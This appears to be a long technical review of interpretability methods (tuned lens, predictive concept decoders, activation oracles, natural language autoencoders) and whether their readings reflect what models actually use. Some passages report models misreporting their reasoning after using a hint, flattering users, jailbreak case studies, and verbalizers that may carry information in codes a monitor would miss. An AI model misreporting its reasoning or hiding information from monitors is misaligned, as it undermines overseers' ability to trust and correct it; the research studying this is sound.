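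Pranav Viswanath found a similar split when he repeated the planted-thought experiment on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. When he added the remainder of a concept vector, the model denied that anything had been planted, but the remainder still had causal effects. A model's ability to report a concept is therefore a poor general test of whether the concept affects its behaviour, and a small J-space effect on one task doesn't mean the concept is unused.

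### Concepts that are not single tokens

The lens has one vector per token, so it has no single vector for a concept that takes several tokens, and it shows "blackmail" only as "black". This limitation also affects the swaps. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, the country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and the number swaps in none. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept's J-lens vector was weak before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match their tokens.

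As a partial remedy, the researchers built vectors for about 12,700 common words from activations just before each word. These vectors worked almost equally well regardless of how many tokens a word had, while the J-lens did much worse on words with more tokens. When the researchers swapped the vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, the model changed its answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The remainder left by the J-lens must therefore include some content that the model can put into words.

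The 10% figure therefore measures only one dictionary and is not an upper limit on verbalizable content. A more elaborate method, which used short phrases instead of single tokens, explained 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5. The two figures are not comparable, because the researchers rescaled the activations before applying the second method so that all directions varied equally, which alters variance shares without changing the network.

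A list of concepts also leaves out how they relate, so it can't distinguish a dog biting a man from a man biting a dog. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space contains information about these roles, using positive controls to confirm that the method could detect a causal effect. It found that the lens picks up what a model would report about the roles, but not the internal links that assign them.

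### Replications on other models

Nanda and two collaborators replicated several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using an average over only 25 texts. Nanda expects errors in the lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for reading, because deleting an imperfect vector removes only part of the concept and also disturbs unrelated content. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on a much smaller, older model. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large production models and leave open whether smaller ones have a comparable J-space.

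## Predicting the output from a bottleneck

Gurnee and colleagues derived their lens from an activation's effect on the output. Other researchers train a decoder to predict the output from a layer, and readers can easily mistake an accurate prediction for evidence that the layer affects the output.

A splice-in test rebuilds an activation from a code c and runs the network's own later layers, g, on it. A predictive decoder instead maps c directly to ŷ, a prediction of the network's output. The network never runs on the code, and g only provides the outputs that the decoder is trained to match.

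A tempting argument says that the code comes from this layer and predicts the output, so the output must depend on what the code contains. The gap is that the input is a common cause of both. When a and b correlate at 0.9 in the toy network, where h = (10a, b) and y = b, a bottleneck that keeps only c = 10a allows the forecast

ŷ = 0.09c = 0.9a,

which has the R² of 0.81 found earlier, although g ignores a. The forecast is also fragile. On new inputs where a and b are uncorrelated, its mean squared error rises from 0.19 to 1.81 and its R² falls to −0.81, although the network itself works as before.

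In the variant with a skip connection, the code c = b predicts the output with an R² of 1, although the output doesn't depend on the hidden layer.

Splicing in a reconstruction doesn't fully remove the problem. A decoder trained to rebuild both coordinates from c = 10a returns (10a, 0.9a), because it estimates b from its correlation with a. The output is then 0.9a, and the splice recovers 81% of the loss. Only an intervention that separates a from b shows that g ignores a.

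### What activations can add to the input

A layer cannot add information to its input, and this also applies to predictions of the output. Because the input x fixes the activation h in a deterministic network, any output y satisfies

I(y; h | x) = H(h | x) − H(h | x, y) = 0.

This holds even if the model draws its words at random, because the activation contains no information about the draw beyond what x provides. Someone with the whole input and a copy of the network could calculate everything the activation reveals.

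A claim that activations add information must therefore be about a reader with some limitation. The reader may be unable to do the network's computation, in which case the layer can add usable information, as defined earlier for a restricted set of predictors. Or the reader may not know the target model's weights. If developers fine-tune a model on the fact that an invented person called Maria Silva likes pizza, this reader can't infer "pizza" from the text "My name is Maria Silva", but the model's activations on that text might contain it. Sion (2026) concludes in *Before the Choice* that a comparison with what a reader could reconstruct from the input is part of the claim itself.

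### The tuned lens

The simplest predictive decoder is a linear map. The logit lens, an older method, applies the model's final normalisation and its output matrix W_U to an intermediate activation, as if the remaining layers did nothing. It often fails in early layers, where the model may represent the same content along different directions. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a learned correction for each layer ℓ:

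TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓh + b_ℓ).

They kept the language model frozen and trained A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities and the lens's. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the true next token, so training does not reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model lacks. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, it predicted text much better than the logit lens.

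However, the training objective doesn't distinguish a component that later layers use from one that is only correlated with the answer. Suppose that b has mean 0 and variance 1, the hidden layer is h = (b³, b), and the reader g cubes the second coordinate, so y = b³. The best linear predictor puts all its weight on the first coordinate and is exactly right, although g doesn't use that coordinate. The average derivative of y with respect to h is (0, 3), which correctly identifies the second coordinate as the one g uses. The Jacobian lens uses averages of this kind.

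The same objective can make the tuned lens skip intermediate steps. When a model works out how many legs a spider has, training rewards the lens for showing "8", not "spider". If a middle layer represents "spider" and "legs", the linear map can combine the two into a high score for "8" before the model has computed the number. Gurnee and colleagues report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead this way on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, and they found it less useful than the logit lens for inspecting those steps.

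Besides measuring predictive accuracy, Belrose and colleagues tested whether the model uses the directions that influence the lens. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's activations by setting the component along each to its mean. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In Pythia 160M, they also replaced the components along the lens's ten most influential directions with those from another input. The resulting changes in the lens's and the model's outputs were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. These interventions are good evidence that the lens mostly reads directions the model uses, but they don't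 show that the model uses them for the same intermediate step.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

A tuned lens produces only a prediction of the next token. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, wanted a decoder that could answer questions about a model's behaviour in words, using a short list of concepts that people can inspect. Their method, from the research organisation Transluce, has two parts:

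1. An encoder multiplies each token's activation by a learned matrix, which gives a strength for each of 32,768 concepts. It keeps the 16 largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.
2. A decoder, which is a copy of the target model with a small set of trainable changes to its weights, receives these 16 concepts for each token and a question in ordinary language. It never receives the original activation.

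The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions. Huang and colleagues trained the system on Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. In the first stage, they cut web text into 48-token passages. The target model read the first 32 tokens, the encoder compressed its layer 15 activations on tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicted the last 16. They trained the encoder and decoder together on 72 million tokens. In the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the target model had assumed about a user, such as the user's job.

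In the first stage, the decoder predicts the web page's actual continuation rather than the target model's output. Huang and colleagues also tried matching the target model's predictions and got similar but slightly worse results. A concept can therefore help the decoder by describing the text, whether or not the target model relies on it.

The system eventually matched LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder receives the whole activation, on questions about gender and age, two user attributes left out of training. The bottleneck therefore did little harm to performance on this task. Replacing the system's encoder with one from an SAE trained on reconstruction gave poor results, so a dictionary that reconstructs activations well is not necessarily good for predicting answers.

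#### Case studies

Huang and colleagues then tested the decoder on unusual behaviour, including three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that trick a model into giving instructions it would normally refuse. They counted how often each method's answer mentioned the harmful action. With a jailbreak that presents the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder mentioned it about 50% of the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. With another jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's score, which means that the 16 concepts left out information the activations contained.

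The harmful request is in the prompt, so a reader of the text could also find it. Some baselines tested this by showing the target model a transcript and asking what the assistant had been thinking about. The decoder did better on average. This supports a claim about usable information, since Llama 3.1 8B gets more from its activations through this decoder than from rereading the text, though a stronger model reading the transcript might not need the activations.

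In another test, the prompt asked for a prime number, such as the 9,950th, and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the target model usually made up a clever method. The decoders mentioned the hint far more often, and the one without a bottleneck mentioned it most. This is a useful result about the model's self-reports, but the hint was again in the input.

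The clearest evidence that the decoder gets information from the activations comes from a test where that information was not in the text. The researchers added a vector for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to the activations on the message "Hi." The decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than either LatentQA or the target model did. However, an ordinary SAE's dictionary surfaced more relevant concepts than the new encoder's did.

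The decoder's output can also suggest reasons for behaviour, but these are harder to check. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, its stated reason was typically the user's safety, but the decoder's output included legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included "legal or formal contexts". Huang and colleagues treat this as corroboration and acknowledge that it is difficult to test why the model refused.

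The corroboration is weak for two reasons. The decoder reads the same concepts that are supposed to confirm its answer, although their descriptions come from a separate procedure. Also, requests for help with crimes involve legal matters, so a legal concept could be active on all of them without affecting the refusal. It would help to know how often the concept is active on harmless requests, particularly since its description also covers full stops.

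Huang and colleagues argue that when an assistant succeeds at a task with a verifiable outcome, "its competence implies understanding" of the model's internal structure. This argument is more convincing for some of the future tasks they propose, such as choosing which neurons to ablate to change a behaviour, because success at them requires affecting the model. The forecast from a in the toy network is a counterexample for tasks that involve predicting behaviour.

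### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations without needing a list of concepts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) add activations from a target model to placeholder tokens in a fine-tuned copy of that model, then ask the copy a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained these oracles on about a million examples, with tasks that included answering questions about system prompts, yes/no classification, and predicting the text before or after the activation.

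Without a concept bottleneck, there is no short code to inspect, and the oracle can do a lot of computation itself. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might combine these clues and correctly answer "Irish", even though the target model never drew that conclusion. The same problem is at issue in the dispute over probe capacity, except that here the probe is a full language model.

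### When the input text is enough

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether the usual benchmarks for such methods require activations at all. They use "privileged information" to mean information that someone can get from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They examined two methods in which one language model, the verbalizer, describes another model's activations in words. LatentQA trains the verbalizer and gives it the activations of every token at one layer. Patchscopes uses a verbalizer without this training, inserts a single activation into each of its layers in turn, and counts the result as correct if any of the outputs contains the right answer.

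The six tasks ask for facts, such as the currency of the United States. The baseline model received the original text and the question, but no activations. All three methods used Llama 3.1 8B. An answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens.

| Fact requested | Text only | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Country of a food | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
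| Position of an athlete | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

With Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.68 for the text-only baseline, 0.61 for LatentQA and 0.27 for Patchscopes. With Llama, LatentQA did significantly better than the text-only baseline on the two athlete tasks. This may be because LatentQA was trained to answer briefly, and a wordy answer can run past the 20-token limit.

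LatentQA never receives the original text, so it must get the country's name from the activations. These scores therefore do not show that the verbalizers ignore activations. But once LatentQA has the name, it can supply the currency from its own knowledge, so a high score on these tasks is not evidence that the target model had retrieved the currency.

#### Rebuilding the text first

This explanation works only if the activations preserve enough of the text. Li and colleagues checked this with an inversion experiment, training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild the input text from activations. They applied this model to layer 15, then gave only the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama.

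With the activations of all tokens, this two-step method averaged 0.64 across the six tasks, the same as LatentQA. When LatentQA was also limited to layer 15, it averaged 0.61 but still led on the athlete tasks. With a single activation and the best inversion model, the two-step method averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes with many attempts and about 0.10 with one. The results show that a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the text and answering from it, but not that it works this way internally.

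Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, developed this two-step procedure into a standalone method. They trained a model to rebuild a text from the activation at its last token, rewarded it for preserving the gist, details, names and numbers, and had a separate model answer questions from the rebuilt text alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, their best version answered 62.5% of gist questions correctly, compared with 38.0% for an activation oracle and 42.2% for LatentQA. When an answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the rebuilt text lacked the fact or the second model misread it. But the score measures recovery of the source text, so it doesn't test for knowledge that only the target model has.

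#### When the two models know different things

Li and colleagues tested for such knowledge by fine-tuning target models on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a country and a favourite food. In the original data, the attributes fit stereotypes about the name. A second version shuffled them between people, and a third used invented names and attributes. The verbalizers were not trained on the biographies. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama.

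| Biographies learned by the target | Text only | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Names and attributes invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LatentQA's success depended on whether a stereotype gave the right answer. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. Patchscopes did best on sports and board games, probably because it makes many attempts and these categories have few common answers.

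The zeros could also mean that the facts were not readable from the activations. To check, Li and colleagues made a larger set of 200 invented people, with at most ten possible values per attribute, and trained a linear probe on the target's activations. The probe averaged 0.25 on people left out of its training. A LatentQA verbalizer that had learned the invented biographies averaged 0.24. With so few possible answers, neither score is far above what guessing could achieve, so the probe is only weak evidence that the facts were readable.

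In a more telling reverse test, Li and colleagues gave verbalizers trained on the biographies activations from an ordinary Llama model that wasn't. A faithful verbalizer should have scored close to chance, but LatentQA averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37, slightly higher than when the target model had also been trained on the biographies (0.24 and 0.35). The verbalizers needed only the name from the activations and supplied the other facts from their own training.

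These experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly question-answering tasks. Li and colleagues don't rule out that verbalization can work, and they leave open whether larger verbalizers would be more faithful.

### Knowledge that is not in the text

Some readers do recover facts that are in neither the input nor their own training data. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test with shuffled attributes, fine-tuned target models on 100 invented people, and used only the text "My name is" followed by a name. They trained their oracles only on the original models. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained reader to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%.

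Another test used 20 models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. When asked for the word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle had not learned which word went with which model. The oracle could have gotten some answers right by guessing common words, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

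These scores are low, but the highest achievable scores are probably low too. The fine-tuned models may not have encoded the facts robustly, since they answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly but were near chance on yes/no versions of the same questions. The results contradict any general claim that verbalizers only recover text. They are compatible with the zeros Li and colleagues found, because the oracles had more varied training and the target models were trained on different data. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty.

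*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that the way researchers score an oracle can hide what it detects. On a test for whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated flattery from non-flattery with an AUROC of 0.83.

They also asked the oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. Qwen3-8B scored below 2.10 when given the full text. This is evidence that activations can contain information that a comparable model doesn't extract from the text. On a set of narrower tasks, however, oracles given further training consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

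### Controls for a predictive claim

An input-only baseline should receive everything in the text that the activation could reflect, and its reader should be at least as capable as the decoder. In Sion's study, for example, a model chose a path through a small world described in text, and a probe was used to predict what lay along a path the model had not chosen. The probe's paired accuracy was 0.020, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice reached 0.195.

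A later version of the test showed that a probe could take a shortcut by identifying the chosen path and finding the other by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds with the same choice and the same representations of the candidate paths, differing only in how the unchosen path continued. Accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly above the 50% expected by chance. A probe that guesses at random but always gives opposite answers in the two worlds has a 50% chance of getting both right, rather than 25%.

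Swapping in another model's activations tests whether an answer comes from the target or from the reader. The test should keep the text and question the same but replace the target with a model that lacks the relevant knowledge or behaviour. If the reader still gives the same answer, as LatentQA did with the invented biographies, the answer isn't evidence about the target. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies this idea to a set of fine-tuned models by counting how often the word that identifies one model appears in descriptions of the others. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) includes a condition in which models with hidden concepts produce controlled or uninformative text, which leaves fewer clues in the words themselves.

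A related control pairs a description with the wrong input. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used these shuffled descriptions as a baseline. It also found that a linear probe could detect information about a hint, although no verbalizer, including an activation oracle, expressed that information in text a monitor could use. A description's omission of information is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent.

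Neither control tests whether the target's output depends on the code. That requires an intervention inside the target model, because editing a concept in the decoder's input shows only what the decoder depends on. In the toy network, adding 10 to the code c = 10a raises the decoder's forecast by 0.9, but adding 10 to the first hidden number leaves the target's output unchanged.

To intervene this way with a Predictive Concept Decoder, researchers would need a direction in the target's activations for each concept, which the method doesn't directly provide. The encoder's weights measure a concept, but they can differ from the direction in which the activations vary with it, as the two-channel example from brain imaging showed. The second matrix writes into the decoder, not into layer 15 of the target. Researchers would have to estimate the direction separately, change the target's activations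 along it, and check whether the output changes as the decoder predicts.

One of the case studies has partial support of this kind. Llama 3.1 8B often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, its answers mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons in Llama corrected the errors.

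## Rebuilding activations from a written description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error, so it doesn't require questions with known answers, as training an activation oracle does. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Slava Chalnev had independently developed a similar method. His interim report, *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, described the outputs as often plausible but very lossy, and usually guesses about the surrounding text.

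### From activation to text and back

The verbalizer is a full copy of the target model. The reconstructor is a copy of only its first layers, up to the layer under study, which is usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. An activation h makes a round trip in four steps:

1. The researcher rescales h and inserts it into the verbalizer's prompt, in place of one token's embedding.
2. The verbalizer writes a description z, which consists of four or five short passages and has fewer than 500 tokens.
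3. The reconstructor reads z. A learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction ĥ.
4. The error is ‖h − ĥ‖², where h has been scaled to length 1.

An unmodified copy of the target model has never received an activation as a token embedding, and it responds to one with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

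The second stage trains both models together, without summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because its weights affect the error only through the words it happens to sample. For the open models, the researchers sample several descriptions of each activation, give each the reward

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²,

and make the better-scoring descriptions more likely. In practice, they apply a logarithm to the error and add a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its style after the supervised stage. FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

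At an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, the typical error is still 45% to 63% of an activation's typical distance from the mean.

### What the score measures

A high FVE is direct evidence only that a description carries information about the activation. It does not directly show that the description's statements are true or that the model uses what they describe, even when the description is fluent.

In the toy network, where h = (10a, b) and y = b, the FVE can be high even when the description is false or the output doesn't depend on what it describes. If the verbalizer correctly states the value of a and nothing else, the reconstruction (10a, 0) has an FVE of about 99%, but the output doesn't depend on a. If the verbalizer instead states both numbers with their signs reversed, and the reconstructor has learned to reverse them back, the FVE is 100%, although every statement about a nonzero number is false.

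As with other bottlenecks, recoding the text can make its true statements false without changing the score, as long as the reconstructor undoes the recoding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction error doesn't require the text to be readable or its meaning to be related to the activation. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE went up.

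In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) illustrate the argument with a description that links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The word list may be enough to locate the activation, so the claim about the decision can be false without making the reconstruction worse. If the claim does affect the reconstruction, training rewards it for moving the vector closer to the original activation h, whether or not the model is making that decision.

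The reconstructor starts as part of a language model, so a passage about dogs already gives it activations related to dogs. This makes true descriptions in ordinary language easier to learn from at first, but a reconstructor can also learn to read codes in which words don't have their ordinary meanings.

### Information about the activation

A high FVE on new activations shows that the reconstructor can recover a good deal from the text, but not that the text contains more than the input did. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the input instead of a description and reached an FVE of 0.64. They compared it with an NLA that received activations from 12 positions and reached about 0.8. The 12-position NLA's descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the input on average, compared with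 2.8 for a standard NLA.

An NLA cannot always copy its whole input, because many training texts exceed the length limit for descriptions. Experiments also show that copying is not the full explanation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to models fine-tuned with a secret word, like those in the test of activation oracles. The verbalizer produced three different answers for three such models that had the same base and were given the same text. It had not been trained on these models, so the difference had to come from their activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* recovered the secret word for most of its models by describing how the fine-tuned model's activations differed from the original model's.

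Descriptions can also make information easier to use. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the information was already in the text but was harder for Qwen to use in that form.

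### Whether the statements are true

The descriptions contain many false claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and check them against the text. About 64% of claims about the general theme were right, compared with about 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Most false claims were still related to the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the text.

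The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training while FVE rose. If the score rewarded truth strongly, the rate should have fallen.

#### Deleting and replacing claims

To test whether the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were too noisy to judge individual claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this order if the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the subject, since true claims are usually the most closely related.

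Claims that recurred across several of the last ten tokens were also more likely to be true, which gives readers a practical check.

False details can even carry much of the information. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* trained an NLA on Qwen 3.6-27B and found that the input supported only about 10% of the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions. Swapping these details for others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.072. This is compatible with the deletion results because a swap adds a misleading clue instead of only removing one.

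The researcher then added a reward for details that appear word for word in the input. Over 800 training steps, the share of matching details rose from 0.124 to 0.417, but FVE rose only from 0.413 to 0.419. Descriptions that differ greatly in accuracy can therefore get nearly the same FVE. The result comes from one model, and a verbalizer can earn this reward by copying names. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly because they became vague. Rewarding accuracy only for a short phase at the end of training improved it with much less vagueness.

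#### Tests for hidden codes

A verbalizer could also pass information through word choice or order, in a code that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing each description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered FVE substantially, but those changes also remove ordinary content.

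These tests are good evidence that most of the information is in what the words mean. They don't show whether the description is true, because a paraphrase of a false description is also false.

#### Starting from false descriptions

The supervised stage teaches the verbalizer what a description should look like, so the summaries used in that stage might determine how truthful the final NLA is. A group of researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. They trained one NLA on ordinary summaries and another on summaries that Claude wrote under instructions to make every statement false, then ran the same reinforcement learning on both. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

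| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after supervised training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after supervised training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries reached almost the same FVE as the ordinary NLA, although more than 99% of its claims remained implausible. In the ordinary NLA, reinforcement learning raised FVE and cut the share of plausible claims by nearly two-thirds.

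The researchers offer two explanations, and both could be true. First, a few true fragments may be enough for a decent reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the final words of the text correctly even when it invented everything else, and an NLA trained on only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode, like the reversed signs in the toy network.

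Reinforcement learning removed content that was useless for reconstruction. When every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the verbalizer first learned to repeat it and then dropped it completely within 100 training steps. The sentence used up tokens without distinguishing one activation from another. Training can still keep a false claim that varies with the activation, because such a claim can help reconstruction.

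The study used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. Even its ordinary NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so larger NLAs may depend less on their starting summaries. The comparison also shows that FVE is a poor guide to which of two NLAs is more truthful, because the Opus 4.6 NLA was more accurate even though its FVE was lower, at about 0.61.

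### Whether the model uses what a description mentions

A description can be edited and turned back into an activation, which makes it possible to intervene on the target model in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the NLA's descriptions of Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was already planning its rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the original activation:

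h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖, with Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original.

The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" at strengths of 0.5 and above, where the added vector is at least half as long as the activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat".

This shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a direction that affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned "rabbit" at this position, since a vector that generally promotes the word "mouse" might have the same effect. It also doesn't test the whole reconstruction, because the formula uses only the difference between two reconstructions and keeps the original activation, including everything the description left out.

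#### Replacing the activation

Direct patching, which is more demanding, replaces the original activation at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited description, rescaled to the original length. This didn't change Opus 4.6's behaviour, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

Patching one token position doesn't block every route the information can take, and this affects the two results differently. Later tokens can still attend to "carrot" and "grab it" and, in the early layers, to the unpatched line break. The failure on Opus 4.6 doesn't show that the description lacked the plan, because the model may have worked out the rhyme again from the rest of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens,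 or may not survive reconstruction well enough.

The success on Haiku 3.5 is more informative, because the other routes were presumably available there too and still led to "rabbit", and the reconstructed activation was enough to override them. But a sensible second line doesn't show that the description preserved everything else the model needed from that position, since the model could get the subject and the metre from the rest of the text.

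#### Changing a reward into a penalty

In another experiment, a system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The written descriptions of its activations did mention the reward, particularly at the token that closes the formula. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of that token, averaged the resulting differences in the rebuilt activations, and added the average to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

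The edit didn't name the new answers, so a general push towards the edited word is a less plausible explanation here than it was for "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief about the situation that the model forms before choosing a number. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which adding the vector is like telling the model in a prompt that even numbers are penalized, and the model would respond to that whatever its original state was. On either reading, something at that token affects the choice.

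The researchers altered only one token in the system prompt, so the steering must also influence later positions through attention. That makes the effect more impressive, but it does not show how much of the reward information passes through this token in ordinary runs. The behaviour was fragile, since it depended on the size of the reward in the formula and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

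#### How much the description contributes

Editing a description can steer a model even where reconstruction is poor. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B. The NLA's FVE was 0.63 on web and chat text but only 0.30 on the model's written reasoning. At 35 points in one reasoning trace where the model was about to start doubting its work, Vitenko edited the description to predict that the solution would continue instead. Adding the average resulting difference in the reconstructed activations at paragraph breaks shortened answers on the GSM8K math problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by only 0.82 percentage points.

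Vitenko did not test whether the verbalizer's own text was necessary. If two handwritten sentences give an equally good direction, the experiment shows that the reconstructor is useful for turning text into steering vectors, but not that the verbalizer described anything correctly.

Some descriptions report the elements of a decision but not the causal link between them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood pressured two models to choose a particular answer and compared their answers with those they gave without pressure. On three sets of survey questions, a classifier that read the descriptions could identify the chosen answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but could identify whether the pressure had changed the answer with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.60, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. It did better at identifying changes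 on a fourth set (0.83 to 0.92), but that set contained only 32 distinct claims.

The information was at least partly in the activations. In the clearest case, a linear probe detected the change with an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.577 from the description. Sood also added to descriptions a sentence stating whether the pressure had worked. A true sentence improved the reconstruction no more than a false one, so the score did not reward the verbalizer for mentioning the causal link.

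### The missing splice-in test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no splice-in test with unedited reconstructions, and no one else appears to have published one. We therefore don't know how much of the information that the output depends on survives an NLA's bottleneck.

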